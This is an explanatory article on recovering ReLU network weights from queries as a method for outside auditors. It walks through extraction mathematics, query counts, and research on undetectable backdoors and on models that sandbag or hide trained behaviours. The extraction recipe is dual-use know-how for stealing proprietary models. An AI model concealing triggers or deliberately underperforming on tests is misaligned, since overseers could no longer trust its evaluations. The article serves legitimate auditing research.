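# Recovering a neural network's weights from queries as a way to audit it

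## What can an auditor not see when a model can only be queried?

Parameter extraction means calculating a neural network's weights from its answers to chosen inputs. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes, and companies that run commercial models usually keep them secret. Researchers have extracted the weights of some small networks almost exactly, and most of them describe the technique as a kind of theft. It might also interest auditors. An auditor here is someone outside the provider (the company or body that runs the model) who examines the model for risks, bias or breaches of rules. Auditors often have little more access to the model than an ordinary customer.

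### Networks, layers and weights

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or the figures on a loan application, and returns one or more numbers, such as a score for each possible label. It computes them through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In most of the networks whose weights researchers have extracted, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

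Suppose a neuron in a loan model has two inputs, income and debt in thousands of dollars, with weights 0.5 and −0.8 and a bias of −10. For an income of 60 and a debt of 20, the total is 30 − 16 − 10 = 4, so the neuron outputs 4. For an income of 40 and a debt of 30, the total is 20 − 24 − 10 = −14, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) write a layer as Ax + b, where the matrix A holds the weights and the vector b the biases. They distinguish the architecture, which is the number and size of the layers, from the parameters, which are the values in every A and b. (Many writers call all the parameters "weights".) People choose the architecture, and training sets the parameters by repeatedly adjusting them until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Even a toy network has many parameters.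 One that they studied, with 784 inputs for the pixels of a handwritten digit, one layer of 128 neurons and a single output, has 784 × 128 + 128 = 100,480 weights.

### What an external audit is for

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that outside audits can find problems, push developers to take more care, and show regulators and scientists how a system behaves. They also say that audits give the public some basis for trusting developers who pass, and that they are a compromise between keeping a model entirely secret, which rules out scrutiny, and publishing it, which lets anyone misuse it. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the most capable models to check companies' claims about safety and security,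 using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) reported that outside evaluators often could only query a model, and tended to get days for work that needed weeks. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is also making companies more secretive about their data and architectures, which makes methods that work from the outside more attractive.

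### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort access into levels, with names borrowed from software testing.

Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. Each input together with its output is a query. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, for example some activations (the numbers that neurons pass on for a given input) or the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to fine-tune the model. Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly, and fine-tuning is further training on new examples. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the model was built and used, such as source code, documentation, training data, the provider's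 internal test results and deployment details. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any white-box procedure indirectly but cannot copy the weights.

Their paper ties each auditing technique to the access it needs:

| Technique | What the auditor needs | Lowest level that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model and then transferred; automated searches without gradients | Queries | Black-box |
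| Attacks guided by output probabilities | Probabilities | Grey-box |
| Attacks that follow gradients; hybrids of these with other attacks | Gradients | De facto white-box |
| Attacks on internal activations; mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a network do) | Weights and activations | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities | Permission to train | De facto white-box |
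| Copying the weights | No restriction | White-box |
| Reviews of method, data and source code; tests that complement the provider's own | Documents and data | Outside-the-box |

"Attack" here means a deliberate attempt to make the system fail, which is an ordinary part of auditing. At best, extraction would let an auditor apply the table's white-box techniques to the recovered weights. The last row would remain unavailable, because recovering the weights does not give the auditor the provider's documents.

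*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) keeps Casper and colleagues' definitions of black-, white- and outside-the-box access. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the terms differently. There, "grey-box" means access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a firm that deploys somebody else's model, without access to the model's internals.

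### Rare failures and hidden triggers

Casper and colleagues object to querying mainly because an AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures outside the usual test sets, such as jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch the model to different behaviour).

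Some arithmetic shows how bad the odds can get. Suppose a failure occurs on a share ε of the inputs from which the auditor draws test cases. The chance that m random queries all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is roughly e^(−mε). As Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out, an auditor who wants to see the failure at least once with probability 1 − η therefore needs

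m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

queries. For 95% confidence η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3. A failure on one input in a hundred then takes some 300 queries, and a failure on one in a million takes about three million.

A failure that is rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. An auditor who thinks of snow can test in snow, so the formula matters for conditions that nobody thought of or that somebody hid. For the worst case, Srivastava imagines trigger inputs scattered as if at random. Even if the auditor uses earlier answers to choose each query, the chance of hitting a trigger within m queries is at most mε. Ten thousand queries would find a one-in-a-million trigger at most 1% of the time.

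Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger that an auditor can't find by querying the model. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, tests it on held-back data and finds its accuracy acceptable. But the firm keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few trivial details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. Without the key, no feasible amount of querying will find even one input on which the doctored classifier and an honest one disagree.

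The same paper shows that for certain kinds of network, including ReLU networks with a single layer between input and output, a trainer who controls the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that even someone with all the weights and the training data can't detect. Cruder triggers can be found in the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examined the weights of two small language models without running them, and named a word or word fragment from the trigger phrase in 14 out of 14 ordinary cases. Access to the weights therefore improves the odds of finding a hidden trigger, by an amount that depends on who hid it, but doesn't guarantee finding it.

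Casper and colleagues raise four more objections to relying on queries. An auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately, such as the model without a filter that screens its output. The results depend on which inputs the auditor chose, and a provider who knows the tests can fix those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations of single decisions based only on inputs and outputs are often wrong about the cause. Finding a failure from outside also reveals little about how to repair it.

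A single query can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of queries can show that a model has none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who queries it as a conservative and as a liberal gets only samples of its behavior. If the auditor could inspect the model's activations and found that they carried no information about the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to them.

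### O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil, whose company ORCAA audits algorithms, rejected all five objections in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil argues that auditors need not invent unusual inputs. ORCAA uses all the historical data it can get to examine how a system treated actual people. In O'Neil's view, an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, such as a system treating black patients badly, and engineers should work out where and why. O'Neil adds that an auditor who was also paid to fix the system would have a conflict of interest. O'Neil considers a system's internal reasoning unimportant as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests, and calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense". In a statement to the US Senate, O'Neil said that an audit starts by asking for whom the system could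 fail.

This is persuasive for systems that make many decisions about people and keep records of them. A bias against a tenth of all applicants will be visible in the records. But those records come from the companies, sometimes only because a regulator insists, and Casper and colleagues would probably count them as outside-the-box access. An auditor who can only query the model does not have them. The records also cover only past decisions, so a backdoor that its owner has never used leaves no trace in them.

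Recent experiments support O'Neil more than one might expect. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight small models to predict stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical variables. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each: a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or a sudden jump in the prediction at some age or blood pressure. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then audited every model three times through a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two unflawed neural networks, but this hardly improved its descriptions, which accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' output, compared with 94.7% from queries alone.

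Still, the patient groups in this test covered 6% to 13% of the training patients, far more than one in a million. The auditor also reported 1,089 problems that a program could check. Of these, 60% failed the check, though most of those were real but small irregularities.

For language models, the evidence on whether auditors need the weights is mixed. In *AuditBench* (2026), where an AI agent had to discover behaviours that developers had trained a model to conceal, the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where the task was to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests, black-box methods failed and further training of the models did somewhat better. An audit can therefore be useful without weights. The case for access to them is strongest when a failure is rare, when someone may have concealed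 it, or when the auditor has to give evidence that it is absent.

### Three meanings of "copying a model"

An auditor who cannot get the original model might study a copy, but a copy can be faithful in different ways. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer, from fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the outputs match on every possible input. To achieve it, Jagielski and colleagues turned to recovering the weights.

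*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the difference between an accurate copy and a faithful one with a drawing of red crosses and blue dots. The original model is a straight line that should separate them, but it leaves two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A slightly tilted line that misplaces the same four points is a high-fidelity copy. Another line, which gets those four right, is more accurate but less faithful. A thief who wants a working product would choose the accurate line. That line would mislead an auditor, because the audit is meant to find the four mistakes.

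The usual way to copy a model is distillation, which means collecting the original's answers to many inputs and training a second model on them. The second model approximates the original's behaviour but has its own weights. An auditor who examines this copy in place of the original is using it as a surrogate. Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely such copies can match the original, using small pictures of clothing. Even with the original's exact training set, copies matched it on only about 93.4% of ordinary test pictures and about 60% of random inputs, because training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the weights. Fixing those random choices raised the first figure to just 93.7%, since tiny variations in how the hardware calculates still made the models differ.

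Parameter extraction avoids this by calculating the weights directly. Neither it nor any other query-based method can recover the exact original weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x). Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output either. Every ReLU network therefore belongs to a large family of networks that compute the same function, and queries can at most identify the family, but an auditor loses little as a result.

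In practice there are rounding errors too, so Carlini and colleagues use a definition with some tolerance. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for a random x from S,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

This ε is an error in the output, unrelated to the failure rate above. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the two outputs differ by at most 0.01 on at least 99.9% of the inputs. With both at zero, the outputs are identical throughout S. δ matters for audits because a copy can satisfy the definition and still lack a backdoor triggered by less than a fraction δ of the inputs. Carlini and colleagues report their errors both for δ = 10⁻⁹ and for δ = 0, which allows no exceptions.

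### Five kinds of answer

How much a query reveals depends on what the system sends back. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and then usually converts these into probabilities that add up to one. Say the raw scores for a picture are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for fox. Jagielski and colleagues list five kinds of answer that a provider might return:

1. The label alone, also known as a hard label: cat.
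2. The label with its score: cat, 0.876.
3. The scores of the top few classes: cat 0.876, dog 0.118.
4. The scores of all classes: cat 0.876, dog 0.118, fox 0.006.
5. The raw output: 4, 2, −1.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that raw outputs reveal the most and labels the least. If a network has only one output number, its label tells the auditor only whether that number is above zero. Even a full set of probabilities omits some information, since raw scores of 14, 12 and 9 produce the same probabilities as 15, 13 and 10. Casper and colleagues class a language model's output probabilities as grey-box information, so not all of these outputs count as black-box access. Many auditors don't get some of the outputs that cryptographers treat as ordinary query responses.

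Carlini and colleagues compare extraction to codebreaking. The weights are the secret key, the queries are messages the codebreaker can choose, and nobody designed neural networks to withstand this kind of attack. The researchers had thieves in mind, but an auditor who can only query a model is in much the same position as a thief. Could that auditor compute the weights the provider withholds?

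## How can queries reveal the weights of a ReLU network?

For small ReLU networks the answer is yes, with a long list of conditions. In the slides for a 2020 conference talk, Carlini and colleagues asked whether someone with only query access could extract a network's hidden parameters, answered "Yes", and added an asterisk. Their footnote limits the claim to "small fully connected neural networks with ReLU activations with a few layers", which must also calculate in 64-bit precision and return unrounded outputs. (In a fully connected network, every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the layer before it.)

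The method works because a ReLU network's output, plotted against its inputs, is a surface of flat pieces that meet at creases. At each crease one neuron switches on or off, and the position and angle of the crease depend on that neuron's weights.

### Weights as a secret key

Carlini and colleagues compare the weights to a secret key and took their approach from chosen-plaintext attacks on block ciphers, which encrypt data in blocks of fixed size. In these attacks, the codebreaker picks messages, obtains their encrypted forms and tries to calculate the key. Block ciphers and ReLU networks also have a similar structure, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Deep*. A cipher's rounds alternate linear mixing with small nonlinear substitutions, and a network's layers alternate linear steps with ReLUs.

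In differential cryptanalysis, a standard attack on ciphers, the codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ only slightly and studies how the difference passes through the cipher's rounds. Carlini and colleagues do the same by querying a neural network with pairs of nearly identical inputs. They argue that since cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, it would be very surprising if neural networks withstood them by accident.

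Extracting a network's weights differs from breaking a cipher in several ways. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken as soon as someone can distinguish its output from random data, whereas extraction succeeds only if it recovers actual weights. A cipher also has to preserve the whole message so that it can be decrypted, but a network may reduce a picture of 784 numbers to a single score, so countless pictures share the same output. Finally, ciphers use exact arithmetic, while networks use rounded decimals. This difference caused Carlini and colleagues the most trouble, and many parts of their method would be much simpler with infinitely precise numbers.

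### Models without ReLUs

The easiest model to extract is a linear one, f(x) = a·x + b, which is a single neuron without its ReLU. Raising one input by 1 while holding the others fixed changes the output by that input's weight. One query at a starting point and one more for each of the d inputs are therefore enough to recover the whole model.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did much the same to logistic regression, a model that turns a linear score t into a probability σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Since σ has an inverse, we can compute the score from each probability, so d + 1 queries give d + 1 linear equations for the d weights and the bias. Suppose a model with one input returns 0.269 at x = 0 and 0.731 at x = 1. The scores are −1 and 1, so the bias is −1 and the weight is 2.

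Tramèr and colleagues also wrote down equations for networks with 20 neurons in one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). No formula solves those equations, so they adjusted weights step by step until they fitted the answers, much as in ordinary training. Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 99.9% of the tested inputs, but this kind of search can stop at weights that only approximate the original ones.

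### Finding a crease

Carlini and colleagues avoid fitting by working with small regions of input space where the network behaves like a linear model. For any input, neurons with a positive total are active, and the rest are inactive and output zero. As long as this pattern stays the same, each ReLU multiplies its neuron's total by a fixed 1 or 0, so the layers combine into one linear function, f(x) = Γx + β, where Γ and β depend on the pattern.

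The pattern changes at critical points, which are inputs where one neuron's total is zero. For a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights a and bias b, these are the inputs x that satisfy a·x + b = 0. They form a line when x has two coordinates, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, when it has more.

A network with two inputs and a single hidden neuron is enough to show the procedure:

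f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1).

The network's critical points lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 1. On one side of the line the output is 0, and on the other it is 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3. The network's five parameters are two weights, a bias, an outgoing weight of 3 and an output bias of 0. A researcher who knows the architecture but none of these parameters can begin by choosing a line segment in input space and measuring the slope of the output at both ends. To measure a slope, the researcher queries two neighbouring points and divides the difference in output by the distance between them.

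On the line x₂ = 1, with x₁ running from −1 to 2, the output and slope are both 0 at the left end. At the right end, the output is 12 and the slope is 6. The slopes differ, so there is a crease in between. The researcher could find it by repeatedly halving the interval, each time keeping a half whose ends have different slopes. Jagielski and colleagues found a shortcut, extending the two straight pieces until they meet. Here they meet where 12 + 6(x₁ − 2) = 0, which gives x₁ = 0. One more query at that point checks the result, because the true output would almost always differ from the predicted one if several neurons had switched within the interval. The query returns f(0, 1) = 0, as predicted, and (0, 1) is a critical point.

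In a network with one hidden layer, any sufficiently long line crosses each neuron's hyperplane exactly once, unless it is parallel to one of them. A single line can therefore provide a critical point for every neuron.

### From slopes to weights

The next step is to compare the slopes on the two sides of the crease. At (0.1, 1), on the active side, the output is 0.6. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output to 0.66, a slope of 6, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it to 0.57, a slope of −3. At (−0.1, 1), on the other side, both slopes are zero. Crossing to the active side therefore changes the slopes by 6 and −3.

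These numbers are the neuron's weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by its outgoing weight of 3. The researcher doesn't know the 3, but it affects both numbers equally and disappears when one is divided by the other. Carlini and colleagues write this as

(α₊ᵏ − α₋ᵏ) / (α₊ⁱ − α₋ⁱ) = Aⱼₖ / Aⱼᵢ,

where α₊ᵏ and α₋ᵏ are the slopes along input k on the two sides of the crease, and Aⱼₖ is the weight from input k to neuron j. In the example the ratio is −3/6 = −1/2, so the neuron's weights are proportional to (2, −1). The bias follows from the critical point, where the total must be zero: 2·0 − 1·1 + b = 0, so b = 1 on the same scale.

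The formula also works when there are other neurons, because their contributions cancel. With a second neuron, the output in the example could be 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5·ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Near (0, 1), the second neuron is active on both sides of the crease and adds 5 to every slope. The slopes in x₁ and x₂ are then 11 and 2 on one side and 5 and 5 on the other, so they still differ by 6 and −3.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) call the list of ratios a neuron's signature in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They divide each weight by the first, so the signature here is (1, −1/2).

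In their actual program, Carlini and colleagues cross the crease separately along each input, which allows larger steps and so reduces rounding errors. This shows only the sizes of the changes, 6 and 3, not whether the two weights have the same sign. To find out, they change both inputs together. If the weights had the same sign, the slope in that direction would change by 6 + 3 = 9. It changes by only 6 − 3 = 3, so the weights have opposite signs.

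### The missing sign

The ratios still leave two candidates for the neuron's total, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and −2x₁ + x₂ − 1. Both are zero along the same line, but they make the neuron active on opposite sides of it. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call this missing information the neuron's sign. The wrong sign would change what the network computes, because a ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

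With a single neuron, the inactive side is the one where the output is flat, but with two neurons the output can slope on both sides. The slopes near (0, 1) were 11 and 2 on one side and 5 and 5 on the other. This fits a neuron that adds (6, −3) on the first side, if the rest of the network contributes slopes of 5 and 5 nearby. It fits equally well with a neuron that adds (−6, 3) on the second side, if the rest of the network contributes slopes of 11 and 2. Measurements around one crease can't distinguish the two cases, so Carlini and colleagues use information from the rest of the layer.

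They look for a step that changes only the total of the neuron in question. For the two-neuron network, moving from (0, 1) by (1/3, −1/3) raises 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 from 0 to 1 and keeps x₁ + x₂ at 1. The output rises from 5 to 8. The opposite step lowers the first total to −1, but the ReLU still outputs 0, so the network's output stays at 5. The neuron is therefore active where 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 is positive, and the first candidate was right. The signatures are enough to calculate such a step, because a direction that keeps a total constant also keeps its negative constant. But a suitable step may not exist if the layer has more neurons than the network has inputs.

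### Peeling off a layer

Once the researcher knows the weights, biases and signs of the first hidden layer, they can calculate its output for any input. Carlini and colleagues describe this as peeling off the layer. The remaining network is smaller and takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs.

In the two-neuron example, only the linear model c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + d is left to recover, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two neurons. The queries at (0, 1) and (1/3, 2/3) have already given two equations, c₂ + d = 5 and c₁ + c₂ + d = 8. A query at (0, 0), where h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, adds c₁ + d = 3. The solution, c₁ = 3, c₂ = 5 and d = 0, completes the extraction.

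### Forerunners

Most of these steps are older than the 2020 paper. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, by Baum and Lang, describes a method that Baum published in 1991 for networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The method starts with one input the network classifies as positive and one it classifies as negative. Some hidden neuron must switch between the two, and repeatedly querying the midpoint narrows down where. If each input has n components, n such points on the same hyperplane give enough equations to find the neuron's weights. Fitting weights to a fixed set of examples was already known to be intractable in general, even with two hidden neurons. Baum proved that a learner who can choose the queries avoids this difficulty for networks with up to four hidden neurons.

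Baum and Lang also tried the method on a network with 200 hidden neurons that determined whether the number of ones in a string of 200 bits was odd. The search found only 46 of the neurons, yet the resulting copy was right 99.7% of the time, because the missing neurons mattered only for strings with unusually many or few ones. An auditor who relied on such a copy could miss rare failures, even if it worked well enough for other purposes.

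Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) worked out the approach for ReLU networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They were concerned about services that explain a decision by showing how strongly each input affected it, often by returning the model's gradient. The gradient is the full list of slopes, so the recipient doesn't have to estimate them. Subtracting the gradients on two sides of a crease gives one neuron's weights multiplied by its outgoing weight, up to sign. For a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, they proved that a number of queries roughly proportional to h log h is enough, regardless of how many inputs the network has. They concluded that a company offering such explanations would effectively reveal its model.

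Jagielski and colleagues estimated the slopes from ordinary outputs, without gradients, and produced the first practical version for networks with one hidden layer. About one in 10,000 of their slope estimates was wrong. A single wrong weight does little harm by itself, but a neuron's bias is calculated from all its weights, so one wrong weight can also make the bias wrong, which distorts the neuron's total for every input.

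Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of a single hidden layer is essentially the same as this earlier work. They mainly added a way to recover deeper layers too.

### Why deeper layers are harder

If a network has several hidden layers, a search along a line finds critical points from all of them, and a single critical point doesn't show which layer it comes from. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed that the layer can be identified from the shape of the neuron's whole boundary, the set of all its critical points. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and a neuron in the second layer has the total ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. Where both inputs are positive, its boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₁ is negative, it is the horizontal line x₂ = 1, and where x₂ is negative, it is the vertical line x₁ = 1.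 The boundary bends at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it meets the first-layer neurons' boundaries, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.

Rolnick and Körding proved that, apart from exceptional cases, a neuron's boundary bends only where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, and that it bends at every such crossing. If the two layers are adjacent, the amount of bending gives the weight between the two neurons. In principle, this is enough to recover a network of any depth if its boundaries cross in the right places. Their program recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, but it recovered the second layer only in two-layer networks.

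Carlini and colleagues apply the ratio formula at every critical point they find and look for signatures that repeat. A first-layer neuron gives the same signature at each of its critical points, while a deeper neuron usually gives different ones in different places, as the bent boundary above would. The researchers therefore assign repeated signatures to the first layer, then peel off that layer and do the same for the second. Liu and colleagues later found that neurons from deeper layers can also pass this test and be assigned to the wrong layer.

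#### No direct control

The researcher can change the first layer's inputs one at a time, but can't set the second layer's inputs at will because they are the first layer's outputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore make small changes to the network's input in random directions and calculate how each change affects the second layer's inputs. Every measured change of slope gives one linear equation for the unknown weights, and enough independent equations determine their ratios.

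Queries may not yield enough independent equations to recover the weights of deeper layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues count the independent directions in which small changes to the input can move the values entering a layer. In a network with d inputs and d neurons in every layer, half of them active, only about d/2 directions remain after the first layer. Later layers usually remove fewer, because each one mixes the values before its own ReLUs act on them, but a direction lost at a given input never comes back. Liu and colleagues identified this shortage as a main reason the 2020 method stalled in practice after about three layers. With too few independent equations, the method returned wrong signatures. They devised a way to obtain more equations and recovered almost all the weights of some very narrow networks with eight hidden layers.

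#### Inactive neurons

An inactive neuron outputs zero and stays at zero under small changes to the input, so queries near that input can't reveal the weights attached to its output. In the bent-boundary example, (−1, 1) is a critical point of the second-layer neuron, but ReLU(x₁) is zero everywhere nearby, so the crease is horizontal there whatever weight the neuron gives to ReLU(x₁). On average, about half the neurons in a layer are inactive at any input, so each critical point gives only part of a signature.

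Carlini and colleagues combine the parts recovered at different critical points. Suppose one critical point gives (1, 2, ?) and another gives (?, 4, 6). Both include the second entry, but the second list's value is twice as large. Halving that list gives (?, 2, 3), and together the two lists make (1, 2, 3). If two lists share two or more entries and no single factor makes all of them agree, the points belong to different neurons.

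#### Signs in deeper layers

The method for finding signs needs a change to the input that alters one neuron's value and leaves the others unchanged. Deeper in a network, such changes exist only if each layer is much smaller than the one before, about half the size according to Canales-Martínez and colleagues. For other networks, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer. They tested each guess by collecting critical points of one neuron in the next layer and checking whether a single linear equation holds for the hidden values at all of them, which almost certainly happens only if the guess is right. This needs few extra queries but a lot of computation. Ten neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, and 256 neurons have 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

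Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with faster methods, the most general of which they call the neuron wiggle. Starting from a critical point, they calculate the small input change that most affects the target neuron and apply it in both directions. The change passes through to the output on the neuron's active side, but the ReLU blocks it on the inactive side, so the direction with the larger effect on the output is probably the active one. Other neurons also respond and can distort the comparison, so they pooled the evidence from 200 critical points for each neuron. The computing time now grows polynomially with the number of neurons instead of exponentially.

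However, they assumed the signatures were already known, so their experiment tested only half of the procedure. Liu and colleagues report that, on their networks, the wiggle could not confidently determine the signs of some neurons. They combined two of the faster methods to determine those signs, and carried out both halves of the extraction together.

#### Rounding errors

To measure a slope, the researcher subtracts two nearly equal outputs, which magnifies any rounding error. Carlini and colleagues found that the basic procedure gives the first layer's weights with an error of about one in a million. The calculations for the second layer build on these weights, and the error grows to about one in 10,000, which can make recovery of the third layer fail.

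To fix this, they correct each layer before moving on to the next. They use the estimated weights to calculate where a neuron's critical points should be, search nearby for the real ones, and solve for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ (one part in 33,000) to 2⁻³⁵ (one part in 34 billion) or less.

Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, reduce the error by using all of a network's outputs, where earlier methods used one. Suppose the one-neuron example had a second output, −ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1). Crossing the crease would change the slopes as follows:

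| | Change along x₁ | Change along x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 6 | −3 |
| Second output | −2 | 1 |

Both rows are multiples of the neuron's weights, (2, −1), and both columns are multiples of (3, −1), the weights connecting the neuron to the two outputs. Such a table is a matrix of rank one. Rounding makes the rows point in slightly different directions, and the direction that best fits all of them is more accurate than any one row. The extra accuracy requires no more queries because every query returns all the outputs. Abad and colleagues found the improvement especially clear for networks that calculate in 32-bit precision.

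### What queries cannot determine

Even with perfect precision, queries can't reveal the order of a layer's neurons or the positive scale of each neuron's weights, so the one-neuron example could equally be 6·ReLU(x₁ − x₂/2 + 1/2). Carlini and colleagues had to match up the neurons and rescale them before comparing extracted weights with the originals. An auditor checking recovered weights against a provider's file would have to do the same.

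For some networks these are the only ambiguities, but others have more. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that two neurons with identical weights and biases can be merged, and that a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can be removed. Rolnick and Körding describe a less obvious case, in which a neuron in one layer is active only when a certain neuron in the next layer is inactive. The weight between them then never affects the output, even if it is changed slightly. Such networks are too common to ignore. Carlini and colleagues suspect that there are further kinds of ambiguity, because some of their copies gave almost exactly the same outputs as the original even though the researchers could not match the copies' weights to the original's.

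These ambiguities are a minor problem for an auditor, but missing a neuron is more serious. Canales-Martínez and colleagues warn that a limited number of queries may never reach a critical point of a neuron that rarely switches, and they found that some neurons in trained networks were always off. In the first layer, a long enough line will cross even such a neuron's hyperplane, if the system accepts inputs far outside the normal range. The boundary of a deeper neuron can enclose a limited region, which randomly chosen lines may miss.

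Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks of width 3k whose output is zero except on a fraction p⁻ᵏ of inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. They proved that extracting such a network takes on the order of pᵏ queries in the worst case. For pictures with 256 brightness levels and k = 4, the network is only 12 neurons wide, but extracting it could take about four billion queries. A backdoor triggered by so few inputs could escape extraction just as it escapes ordinary testing.

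## How many queries has recovery taken, and for networks of what size?

Researchers have fully or almost fully extracted the networks in the table below, using between 66,000 and 930 million queries for each. All were fully connected ReLU networks that returned raw outputs in 64-bit precision. The researchers knew each network's architecture and could send it any input.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Computing time | Largest output error | Source |
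|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs; hidden layers of 10 and 10 neurons | 210 | 2^16.0 (66,000) | not stated | 4 × 10⁻¹² | Carlini and colleagues |
| 40 inputs; 20, 10 and 10 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 (230,000) | not stated | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | Carlini and colleagues |
| 80 inputs; 40 and 20 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 (370,000) | not stated | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | Carlini and colleagues |
| 784 inputs; 32 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 (600,000) | not stated | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | Carlini and colleagues |
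| 784 inputs; 128 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 (3.0 million) | under an hour | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | Carlini and colleagues |
| 784 inputs; eight layers of 8 | 6,728 | 300 million | 1 h 47 min | 0.003%, on 75% of inputs | Liu and colleagues |
| 3,072 inputs; eight layers of 8 | 25,104 | 930 million | 19 h 31 min | 0.04%, on 74% of inputs | Liu and colleagues |

The weight counts exclude biases. Carlini and colleagues give absolute errors that hold for every input in a large region, while Liu and colleagues give errors relative to the correct output. The networks with 784 inputs take images the size of those in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The one with 3,072 inputs classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, another standard collection.

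### The 2020 results

For networks with one hidden layer, the 2020 method mainly improved accuracy. The earlier method of Jagielski and colleagues took only 1.2 million queries on the network with 128 hidden neurons, but Carlini and colleagues calculate that its copy's output could be wrong by as much as 34. For networks with two hidden layers, the 2020 method also saved queries. Rolnick and Körding's program needed 4.2 million queries for the smallest network in the table, 64 times as many as the 2020 method, and failed in ten attempts on a network with two layers of 20 neurons.

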